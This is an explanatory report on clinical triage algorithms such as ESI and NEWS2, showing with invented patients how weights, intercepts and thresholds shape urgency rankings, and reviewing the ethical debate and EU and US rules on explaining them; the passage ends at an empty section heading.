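# Explaining the weights and biases of a clinical triage algorithm so that experts can evaluate it

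## What does a clinical triage algorithm weigh, and how?

A clinical triage algorithm is a rule or statistical model that ranks patients by urgency, risk or expected benefit, so that staff know whom to treat first. Some are printed flowcharts that a nurse works through when a patient arrives, and others are computer programs that calculate a risk from the patient's record. All of them contain fixed rules or numbers that determine how much a sign, a test result or a personal characteristic counts. A number that raises or lowers the score for one of these inputs is called a weight. A small change in a weight can determine whether a patient gets a bed or stays in the waiting room, so doctors, statisticians and regulators have reason to ask what the weights are and whether they are right.

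Emergency departments in the United States had more than 143 million visits in 2018, and crowding has long been a problem. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), triage is meant to sort arriving patients quickly and give priority to those in more immediate need. Organ allocation is triage in a stricter sense, since it ranks patients for an organ that only one of them can have.

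Triage can go wrong by giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants (undertriage) or a higher one (overtriage). *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) points out that undertriage can delay the recognition of serious illness in that patient, while overtriage uses up resources and worsens crowding for everyone else.

### The Emergency Severity Index

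The most common triage algorithm in US emergency departments is a flowchart called the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of them use. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived it in 1998. The nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) by working through four decision points in a fixed order.

At point A the nurse decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted ventilation or defibrillation. If so, the patient is level 1. At point B the nurse looks for a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress, any of which makes the patient level 2. The nurse goes on to point C only for the remaining, stable patients, and estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. All laboratory tests together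 count as one resource, but a blood count plus a chest X-ray counts as two. At point D the nurse checks vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 per minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider and perhaps assign a more urgent level.

The flowchart has no numerical weights, but the order of its decision points has much the same effect. A yes at point A outranks any combination of findings further down, and no number of expected tests can raise a patient above level 3. The number of free beds is not an input, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns against downgrading patients because there is nowhere to put them, which is common in crowded departments. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales, ESI does not set a time for each level within which a doctor should see the patient.

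Anyone can read this algorithm in full, but nurses often assign the wrong level with it. The association cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and accuracy at point B alone was about 43%. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) compared assigned levels with the later record for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. It classed 3.3% of visits as undertriaged and 28.9% as overtriaged. Undertriage was far more common among the sickest patients. Of those who went on to have a life-stabilising intervention, only 65.9% had received level 1 or 2.

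Error rates of this kind depend heavily on what counts as an error. The University of Bergen's *Using AI to shed light on emergency care* reports incorrect triage in fewer than 1% of patients in the Norwegian cities of Bergen and Trondheim. Its examples of undertriage are low-priority patients who later died or moved to intensive care, whereas the Californian team wrote a separate definition for each ESI level. The gap between under 1% and 32% therefore doesn't measure how much better Norwegian triage is.

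### From point score to language model

A point score makes the weights explicit. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has endorsed the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for detecting acute illness in adults. The Royal College of Physicians, which issued NEWS2 in 2017, recommends it for ambulance crews and hospital wards, and as an aid to triage in emergency departments. Staff measure six vital signs, give each one 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. The table applies the scoring bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) to an invented patient.

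| Observation | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 mmHg | 0 |
| Pulse | 96 per minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total score of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills at 7 or more. The same patient breathing ordinary air would score 5. New confusion would add 3 points, as much as the most extreme pulse or blood pressure. The college's working group arrived at these points by analysing hospital data, reviewing the ranges in other early warning scores, and holding discussions among its members.

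Logistic regression replaces whole-number points with weights that a computer estimates from the records of past patients. It was the most used model in a 2024 review of 60 triage studies that Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, summarise. The formula is:

log-odds = intercept + sum of (weight × input)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −2.2 in this case. Each input is 1 if the patient has the feature and 0 otherwise. The intercept is a constant added to every patient's score. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds back into a risk.

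An invented model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate. Its intercept is −4, and its weights are 1.2 for low oxygen, 0.8 for fast breathing, 1.0 for new confusion and 0.5 for age 65 or over. The hospital treats anyone with a risk of at least 10% as urgent. Patient A is 40 and has low oxygen and fast breathing. Patient B is 70 and newly confused.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
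| Log-odds | −4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −2.0 | −4 + 1.0 + 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Risk | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| Decision | urgent | waits |
| Log-odds if confusion weighs 1.6 | −2.0 | −4 + 1.6 + 0.5 = −1.9 |
| Risk | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Decision | urgent | urgent |

Patient B is the same in both halves of the table. Only the model's weight for confusion changes, from 1.0 to 1.6, and this moves B ahead of A. B switches from waiting to urgent at a weight of about 1.3. With the other inputs held fixed, a weight of 1.0 means that new confusion multiplies the odds of deterioration by 2.7, and a weight of 1.6 means that it multiplies them by 5. Doctors can dispute these claims, and statisticians can check them.

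Boosted trees are harder to interpret. A single decision tree is a short series of splits. It might check whether oxygen saturation is below 92% and then, on one branch only, whether the patient is over 65. Each path ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of these trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. New confusion therefore has no single weight, because its effect on the score depends on which other branches the patient falls into. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a system of this kind that ran alongside triage nurses in six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai network in 2024. Its developers had trained it on 1.8 million past visits. Across 46,912 new visits, it predicted hospital admission with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the nurses.

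A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, much as a regression does, and passes the result through a curve to the next layer. A modest network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 15,100 weights. Experts can in principle inspect every weight, but no single weight measures the influence of confusion or age, because each layer mixes what it receives. Souza and colleagues describe one such network that American researchers applied to 445,925 adult patients to identify the critically ill from data available at triage.

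Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take the free text of a triage note as input. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on judging which of two emergency patients should go first.

### Decision parameters other than weights

Decision parameters are anything fixed in the algorithm that affects its output, including the weights and the intercept. In the invented model, an intercept of −4 gives a patient with none of the four features a risk of 1.8%. Raising the intercept to −3.5 would increase A's risk to 18.2% and B's to 11.9%. Both would then be urgent, but A would still rank ahead of B because every patient's score rises by the same amount.

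Machine-learning texts call the intercept the "bias", but in this report bias always means a systematic error or disadvantage for a group of patients. In the Californian study, for example, Black patients had an 18.5% greater relative risk of undertriage than White patients after statistical adjustment. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* summarises a 2026 study of children's behavioural-health visits, in which the odds of undertriage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children. Both results concern ESI, which is a flowchart and has no intercept.

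The threshold is the score above which a patient counts as urgent. Lowering it from 10% to 7% in the invented model would make patient B urgent, along with every other patient between those two figures, without changing any weight. The designers of NEWS faced a similar choice. In the first version, an extreme reading on a single vital sign (3 points) triggered the same alert as a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient data then found that escalating care on single extreme readings would increase workload by 40% and the detection of adverse outcomes by only 3%. Deciding whether the extra detections were worth the extra work took judgement as well as data. The Royal College of Physicians responded by ranking a single extreme reading below a total of 5, though it still prompts an urgent review on the ward.

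Designers must also choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. The NEWS working group debated at length which outcome to measure its score against, including death in hospital, the need to escalate care and length of stay. Its evaluation used cardiac arrest, unplanned admission to intensive care or death within 24 hours. The Mount Sinai model predicts admission to hospital, which differs from danger because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment at once and still go home the same day.

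The score also depends on how the algorithm encodes its inputs. NEWS2 gives no points for 20 breaths a minute and 2 points for 21. It also has two scales for oxygen saturation, the second for patients who have carbon dioxide build up in their blood, usually because of chronic lung disease. A reading of 90% scores 3 points on the first scale and none on the second, so the choice of scale can change the total by 3 points, as much as new confusion does.

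An algorithm also needs a rule for missing information. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, under NEWS2 staff assume that it is and give the patient 3 points. A computer model that assumed the patient was not confused would rank such patients lower, and its published weights would look the same. Finally, the designers decide which patients the algorithm applies to. NEWS2 is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies may respond differently to acute illness.

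### Measuring whether the ranking is right

Discrimination is a model's ability to score patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model predicted risks of 30% and 12% for two patients who deteriorated, and 20%, 8% and 5% for three who did not. Matching each patient who deteriorated with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, all but the 12% against the 20%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

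Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and 20 of them deteriorate, the predicted risk is half the observed rate. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If all five risks in the previous example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83 because the order would be the same, but the deteriorating patient at 12% would drop to 6% and fall below a 10% threshold.

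External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a different place or time than the patients it was built on. A model might reach an AUROC of 0.88 at the hospital where it was developed and 0.76 at a hospital in another town, where the patients are older or the nurses record confusion differently. Only the second figure is a reliable guide to how well the model will perform at the second hospital.

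Published research provides much stronger evidence on discrimination than on other aspects of performance. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of computer models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients and obtained an AUROC of 0.874. They would expect a comparable new study to find an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922. They also found that many studies reported calibration poorly and lacked external validation, and they caution that a high AUROC does not establish that a model beats ordinary triage at the threshold a hospital would use. In a broader comparison before its launch, using almost 200,000 sets of observations from one British hospital, NEWS discriminated better than 33 other early warning scores for the combined outcome of cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within a day.

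A triage algorithm's threshold affects how many critical illnesses it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Ashour and colleagues project that computer-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has yet observed them in a hospital.

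### Where triage algorithms are in use in 2026

Flowcharts and point scores remain the standard triage tools, and computer models mostly advise the nurse. The best documented of these models is TriageGO, which several American hospitals have adopted. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), the software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, chief complaint, manner of arrival and existing medical problems, and estimates three risks: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. It uses thresholds on the first two risks to recommend level 1 or 2, and the risk of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and may overrule the recommendation.

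After three emergency departments introduced the software, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The study only compared visits before and after the change, and some of its researchers work for Danaher, which makes the software. A shorter stay also does not show whether each patient who moved to a less urgent level belonged there. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* used a stronger design, randomising 18,000 adults equally among ESI, the Manchester system and triage with Infermedica's software.

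Other hospitals use models for narrower tasks. TechTarget reported that UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts has expanded its use of a decision-support tool for triage nurses. According to HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026), Arshya Feizi of Harvard and colleagues built a score for whether an arriving patient needs a bed or can safely receive care in a chair, and a partner hospital that adopted the resulting protocol shortened visits by 11 minutes.

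Some products rank scans. The Financial Express' *Making every minute count* reports that software at the Medanta hospital in Noida, India, flags a suspected blockage in a brain artery and alerts the stroke team within minutes. SimonMed, an American chain of imaging centres, has begun running software that checks abdominal CT scans for urgent findings so that radiologists can open those scans sooner, according to a company press release, Business News This Week's *SimonMed Announces Landmark Deployment of a2z Radiology AI’s Foundation Model*.

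In Britain, many patients now go through triage before they see a clinician, using online forms at their general practice or the NHS 111 website. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that artificial intelligence is used in this process in certain areas, but that little is known about how well it works or for whom. The Canadian province of Alberta, by contrast, has put physicians at the triage desks of six emergency rooms. It announced the plan after Prashant Sreekumar, aged 44, died in an Edmonton hospital where he had waited nearly eight hours with chest pain, according to Global News' *Alberta’s hospital triage program now in operation*.

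### Who the experts are

The people who might evaluate a triage algorithm have different skills and see different things. Triage nurses and emergency doctors see the patient in person, so they can object that a newly confused 70-year-old should not be sitting in a corridor, whatever the score. But they see patients one at a time, and if the algorithm gives a factor slightly too little weight, they will not notice it in a single shift.

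Given enough records, statisticians can establish whether patients like B deteriorate 7.6% of the time or 13%, and whether the weight given to confusion fits the data, without visiting the department. Hospital evaluators, who audit quality and decide what to buy, can test the algorithm on local patients and work out how many extra beds a lower threshold would fill. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared the scan-ranking software used at SimonMed, judge a manufacturer's evidence for a stated use, often before most hospitals have used the product.

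## Why should the weights be explainable when individual patients are affected?

In the invented model above, the weight for new confusion determines whether patient B waits or counts as urgent. A statistician would ask which weight fits the records best. Philosophers and lawyers also ask whether the patient, or the nurse who sends them back to the waiting room, has a right to know the weight and the reason for it.

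A hospital could make a neural network transparent by publishing all 15,100 of its weights, but nobody could tell from the list why one patient ranked above another. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, note that engineers can in principle describe any program completely, though the description may be too unwieldy for a person to follow. They call a system a black box if neither patients nor the people caring for them can understand the reasons for its output. They reviewed 34 papers on whether medical systems must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

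### Four arguments for explanation

The first argument is that a weight helps determine whose need counts for more. Part of this is factual, and statisticians can check it against hospital records. But designers also choose what the model predicts, and that choice can't be settled by records. Suppose one liver is available for two patients. Patient C has a 40% chance of dying within three months without it and would live about 4 more years with it. Patient D has a 10% chance of dying in that time and would gain about 12 years. A score that predicts death on the waiting list puts C first, while a score that predicts years gained puts D first, even though both could be perfectly accurate.

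Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) report in *“Just” accuracy?* that most countries have for two decades given livers to the patients at greatest risk of dying soon, while the United Kingdom has adopted a system that gives each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. Choosing to maximise benefit is not neutral, however precisely benefit is predicted, because older and poorer patients tend to be in worse health and so typically lose out. Rueda and colleagues therefore favour what the philosopher Norman Daniels called "accountability for reasonableness", under which an institution publishes its reasons for rationing and gives people a way to have decisions revised.

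Thresholds involve similar judgements. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If the software has a fixed threshold for recommending antibiotics, its designers have already taken a side in this disagreement.

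The second argument is that a model can be accurate on average and still fail particular patients. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of them take a heart medicine that keeps the pulse from rising when they are seriously ill. The model relies heavily on pulse and is wrong about all 20. It is right for 950 of the other 980 (96.9%), and its overall accuracy of 95% does not reveal the problem. A cardiologist who saw that pulse had a large weight and that the model had no input for the medicine could predict the failure before it harmed anyone.

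Emergency departments see many unusual cases of this kind. Amiot and Potier (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, warn that models do best on common presentations and tend to misclassify rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. They also cite a skin-diagnosis program that was right 69.9% of the time for white patients but 17% for patients with the darkest skin.

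Evaluators can also find such failures without reading the weights, by testing the model separately on each group, provided that they think of the group and the records identify its members. Blackman and Veerapen add that a clinician can compare a patient with the people whose records trained the model, which requires openness about how the model was developed but no explanation of its output. They also point out that a model trained on poor data will have the same defects even if it is explainable. The argument therefore supports publishing the inputs, the training population and the results for each group at least as strongly as publishing the weights.

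The third argument is that patients and clinicians can contest a reason only if they can see it. Suppose a clerk wrongly records patient B's confusion as long-standing. B's log-odds fall from −2.5 to −3.5, and the predicted risk falls from 7.6% to 2.9%. B's daughter knows that her father was lucid yesterday, but she can correct the mistake only if someone tells her what input the software used. A doctor would need to know the weight on confusion to object that it is too small, and the target variable to object that the model predicts hospital admission when it should predict danger.

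Amiot and Potier worry about a patient whom an opaque system labels "low priority" without justification, and who waits longer or gets less attention as a result. Opponents reply that fairness requires good reasons and a chance to challenge a decision, and that hospitals can provide both without explaining the software. This reply has some force in an emergency department, where a second nurse can re-examine the patient faster than anyone could dispute a weight. It works less well for a transplant list, because a patient cannot learn from a second examination why somebody else's claim to the liver was stronger.

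A clinician who answers for a decision needs grounds for it. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, consider a clinician who disagrees with a machine-learning system. She could ask a colleague to explain a disagreement, but if the system is opaque, she cannot tell whether it detected something she missed or made a mistake. Grote and Berens argue that this uncertainty may undermine her expert authority, even if the system makes diagnosis more accurate on average. Some of the writers whose papers Blackman and Veerapen review predict that doctors will protect themselves by following the output, and ask how a hospital can hold doctors responsible while denying them the means to judge the output.

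### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex London published the best-known case against requiring models to be explainable in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London argues that theories about mechanisms have often been a worse guide than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. On this view, a plausible explanation can make people trust a harmful treatment or model.

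London also argues that preferring a less accurate model harms patients. If computer-assisted triage would miss fewer critical illnesses, as Ashour and colleagues project, a hospital that rejected it for lack of an explanation would leave some critically ill patients waiting. London would instead restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Patients would then have the same kind of protection they have with drugs, which regulators approve for stated uses.

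Durán and Jongsma argue that to be justified in believing a black box's output, a doctor needs evidence that the system is reliable. They list four sources: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. A hospital could use all four to assess a program that calculates chemotherapy doses without knowing how the program reached any particular dose.

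They also doubt that explanations can give doctors good reason to trust a black box. Developers often explain one with a second program, which might produce a heat map or a simple decision tree that is supposed to represent how the first one works. But the doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may itself ignore relevant variables or group patients misleadingly, and adding a third program would raise the same problem. This objection does not apply to a point score or a small regression, because the published weights show the actual calculation.

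In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe ways current explanation techniques fail and cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They see thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. While suitable techniques are lacking, they caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

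Human triage is opaque too. Nurses often assign the wrong level even with a printed flowchart, and nobody can see exactly how much weight a given nurse gives to confusion compared with pain. A nurse can give a reason afterwards, but it may not be what swayed her. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods. Statisticians can test a model on thousands of old records overnight and correct it, which they cannot do with a nurse.

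Medicine also tolerates a good deal of ignorance about individual patients. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that as many as two in three patients have a symptom that their doctors never explain in biomedical terms. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors still use these guidelines, and patients consent to treatment. Blackman and Veerapen suspect that demanding more of software is a double standard.

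### Replies to the case against

The comparison with lithium has two weaknesses. First, a doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but she knows what she considered when prescribing it and can hold back if her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. With a black box, she may not know which factors the model used. Second, a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice better than a model's accuracy does. One paper in the 2025 review describes a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during training. At a Thai hospital with poor lighting, it could not grade many of the images because their quality was too low.

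These replies show that one successful trial is not enough, but not that the weights must be readable. Local testing, which London's position already includes, would also have exposed the lighting problem. The disagreement is greater where testing is slow, or where the people who need protection are too few for testing to reveal a problem, as with the 20 patients on heart medicine.

Both sides cite a model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. They did better because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care, so a triage system that ranked them as low risk could deprive them of the treatment that kept them alive. Supporters of explanation say doctors can catch this problem if they can read the model. London replies that the model correctly predicted death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to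 decide who needs care in the first place. He is right about the prediction, but somebody still has to notice that it is unsuitable for triage, and a weight that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma is a clear sign of the problem.

How much accuracy a hospital loses by requiring an explainable model is also in dispute. Blackman and Veerapen reason that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but the loss may be zero. Their argument is about the best models that could exist, whereas a hospital chooses among models that teams have built from limited data, and one team's regression may be more accurate than another's neural network. Rueda and colleagues report that neural networks have predicted liver-transplant outcomes more accurately than linear models, but also that some recent medical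 systems have been both accurate and explainable. A hospital would have to compare the models on its own patients to find out how much accuracy it would lose, if any.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". The 2025 review raises the related objection that a more accurate prediction need not lead to better treatment, because people respond differently to a computer's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, answers the complaint that explanations of black boxes are only approximations by arguing that even approximations can help clinicians understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether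 they do so in practice.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies a doctor in trusting a result, but that acting on the result also requires professional judgement and discussion with the patient. They also suggest adding transparency to their list of evidence for reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

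Rueda and colleagues concede that accuracy matters a great deal when resources are scarce, since an organ given to the wrong patient is wasted, but they object to opaque algorithms on grounds of fair procedure. An opaque ranking does little harm when three livers are available for three suitable patients, because everyone gets one. If there is a fourth patient, someone is left out and may die, and the hospital cannot report how much each variable contributed to a neural network's ranking. Leaving out a patient's ethnicity or address does not rule out discrimination, because a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information.

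The public seems less insistent on explanation than many ethicists. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to give up interpretability when a scarce treatment was at stake. In another study, most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy for decisions about kidney transplants and explanation for decisions in criminal justice. These results are awkward for Rueda and colleagues, who reply that majority preferences cannot settle an ethical question. That seems right, particularly when a hidden weight disadvantages a small minority.

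Blackman and Veerapen conclude that fundamental rights and fair procedure rule out black boxes that decide on their own. They find no convincing case against black boxes that advise clinicians, because clinicians can weigh the output with other evidence and give their own reasons to the patient. This argument works well for a consultant with a full set of test results, but less well for a triage nurse, who may have a few minutes, a set of vital signs and a queue. If the nurse almost always accepts the recommendation, the software is effectively making the decision.

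### What patients, clinicians and evaluators need

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that everyone needs the same explanation. A patient who asks why she is still waiting needs to know what the hospital believes about her condition, whether software affected her place in the queue, and how to get her case reviewed. A regression coefficient is of little use to her. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors must be able to explain what a recommendation means for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works. This may still leave something out. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

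The nurse or doctor at the bedside needs information she can use in seconds. She should see which inputs the software used, which were missing, and whether the patient belongs to a group the software hasn't been tested on. Seeing the main factors behind the recommendation may also help. This information is of little use if she has to follow the recommendation anyway, so Amiot and Potier want staff to keep the authority to override it.

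Evaluators have the strongest claim to the full set of decision parameters because they have the time and training to examine them and test them against records. Their work protects patients who will never ask for an explanation. A court investigating a death may need the same material. One author in the 2025 review expects court experts to want the algorithm's parameters and its training and test data more than an automatically generated explanation.

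*Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial, summarises work by Pierce and colleagues, who argue that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about the current patient. They think the best reason to demand a scientific explanation is that it may improve care for future patients. This reason fits the evaluator's role well, but it is less useful to a patient whose own data the software has misread.

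### What the law requires

European and American rules differ in who gets information and how much they get, but none of the rules below gives patients a general right to see the weights.

| Rule | Who receives information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | the hospital | instructions on how the system performs and how to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | regulators | design choices and the relevance of the parameters |
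| EU AI Act, Article 86 | the patient, on request | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | the patient, on request | the logic behind an automated decision |
| US device exemption | the clinician | the basis of a recommendation |
| US HTI-1 rule | users of certified health-record software | a description of the model, its data and its testing |

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of patients. The technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise and how relevant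 its parameters are. Developers keep this documentation for the authorities, who can also demand the source code in some circumstances. The Act does not cover a program that only applies rules written entirely by people, so it would not normally cover a simple point score like NEWS2.

Article 86 gives patients the right to ask a hospital for a clear explanation of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the hospital uses the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects a patient, and the patient believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rules on fully automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a nurse makes the final choice.

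The duties on high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software can belong to both groups. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, which leaves some doubt about whether patients must also wait to use it.

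Article 15 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the clearest wording is in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Blackman and Veerapen searched the literature in May 2024 and found the question unresolved.

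In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely resolved whether people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions about them, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A hospital could give patient B a useful explanation of this kind, without listing the weights, by saying that low oxygen would have raised the predicted risk from 7.6% to 21% and made the case urgent.

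The credit-scoring firm in the case had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case where a firm claims a trade secret. A judge or regulator may therefore see weights that the patient does not.

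The main limit is that this part of Article 15 centres on fully automated decisions. A decision falls outside that category if a nurse truly exercises her own judgement. But in a 2023 credit case, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a triage score that nurses rarely overrule.

In the United States, explainability can determine whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA asks developers to describe the algorithm's logic, data and test results in plain language, but does not ask them to publish every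 weight.

The FDA relaxed another of the conditions when it revised this guidance in January 2026. It said it would not enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. Triage software is still hard to fit within the exemption, because a clinician facing an urgent decision may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. If the software is a device, the FDA can examine the manufacturer's evidence, but this does not entitle the nurse or the patient to see the parameters.

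A second American rule concerns electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. In January 2024, ONC published a final rule, known as HTI-1, that added requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). Developers must disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, including how they built, validated and maintain it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

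HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says that the software must give users plain-language information about a tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and whether it uses particular demographic or social information. A doctor can therefore learn that a score includes age without learning how much age counts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applies only to tools that developers supply as part of certified software. It therefore does not cover every model that a hospital buys separately or builds itself.

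The health department's proposed HTI-5 rule, set out in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would entirely remove the requirements for these disclosures, which the department calls "model cards". According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the model cards to a nutrition label. The proposal was not yet final in August 2026, when The Regulatory Review described it as a weakening of oversight. If it takes effect, many hospitals will have to negotiate with vendors for information that federal rules now require developers to provide.

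## What can experts learn by reading the weights of a simple model?

A point score or a small regression fits on one page, so a doctor can compare every line with what she knows about the illness.

The sign of a weight is the easiest to check, and a negative weight on a serious illness needs an explanation. The size of a weight means little without its unit. In an invented regression, age has a weight of 0.03 per year and wheezing has a weight of 0.5. Despite its smaller weight, age adds 0.9 more to the score of an 80-year-old than to that of a 50-year-old, which is nearly twice what wheezing adds. Changing the unit also changes the weight, so 0.45 per degree Celsius is the same as 0.25 per degree Fahrenheit.

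An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when an input rises by one unit. It equals e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the weight. Wheezing therefore multiplies the odds by 1.65, and age multiplies them by 1.03 per year or 1.35 per decade. Medical studies often report odds ratios, so a doctor can check whether wheezing had a similar effect in other studies.

The same odds ratio changes the risk by different amounts in different patients. Wheezing raises a 1% risk to 1.6% and a 10% risk to 15.5%. If the hospital treats anyone with a risk of at least 10% as urgent, wheezing changes the decision only for patients whose risk would otherwise be between 6.3% and 10%. A hospital that sees few such patients could get this weight somewhat wrong without doing much harm, but if it sees many, even a small error will move people in and out of the urgent group.

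### The asthma rule

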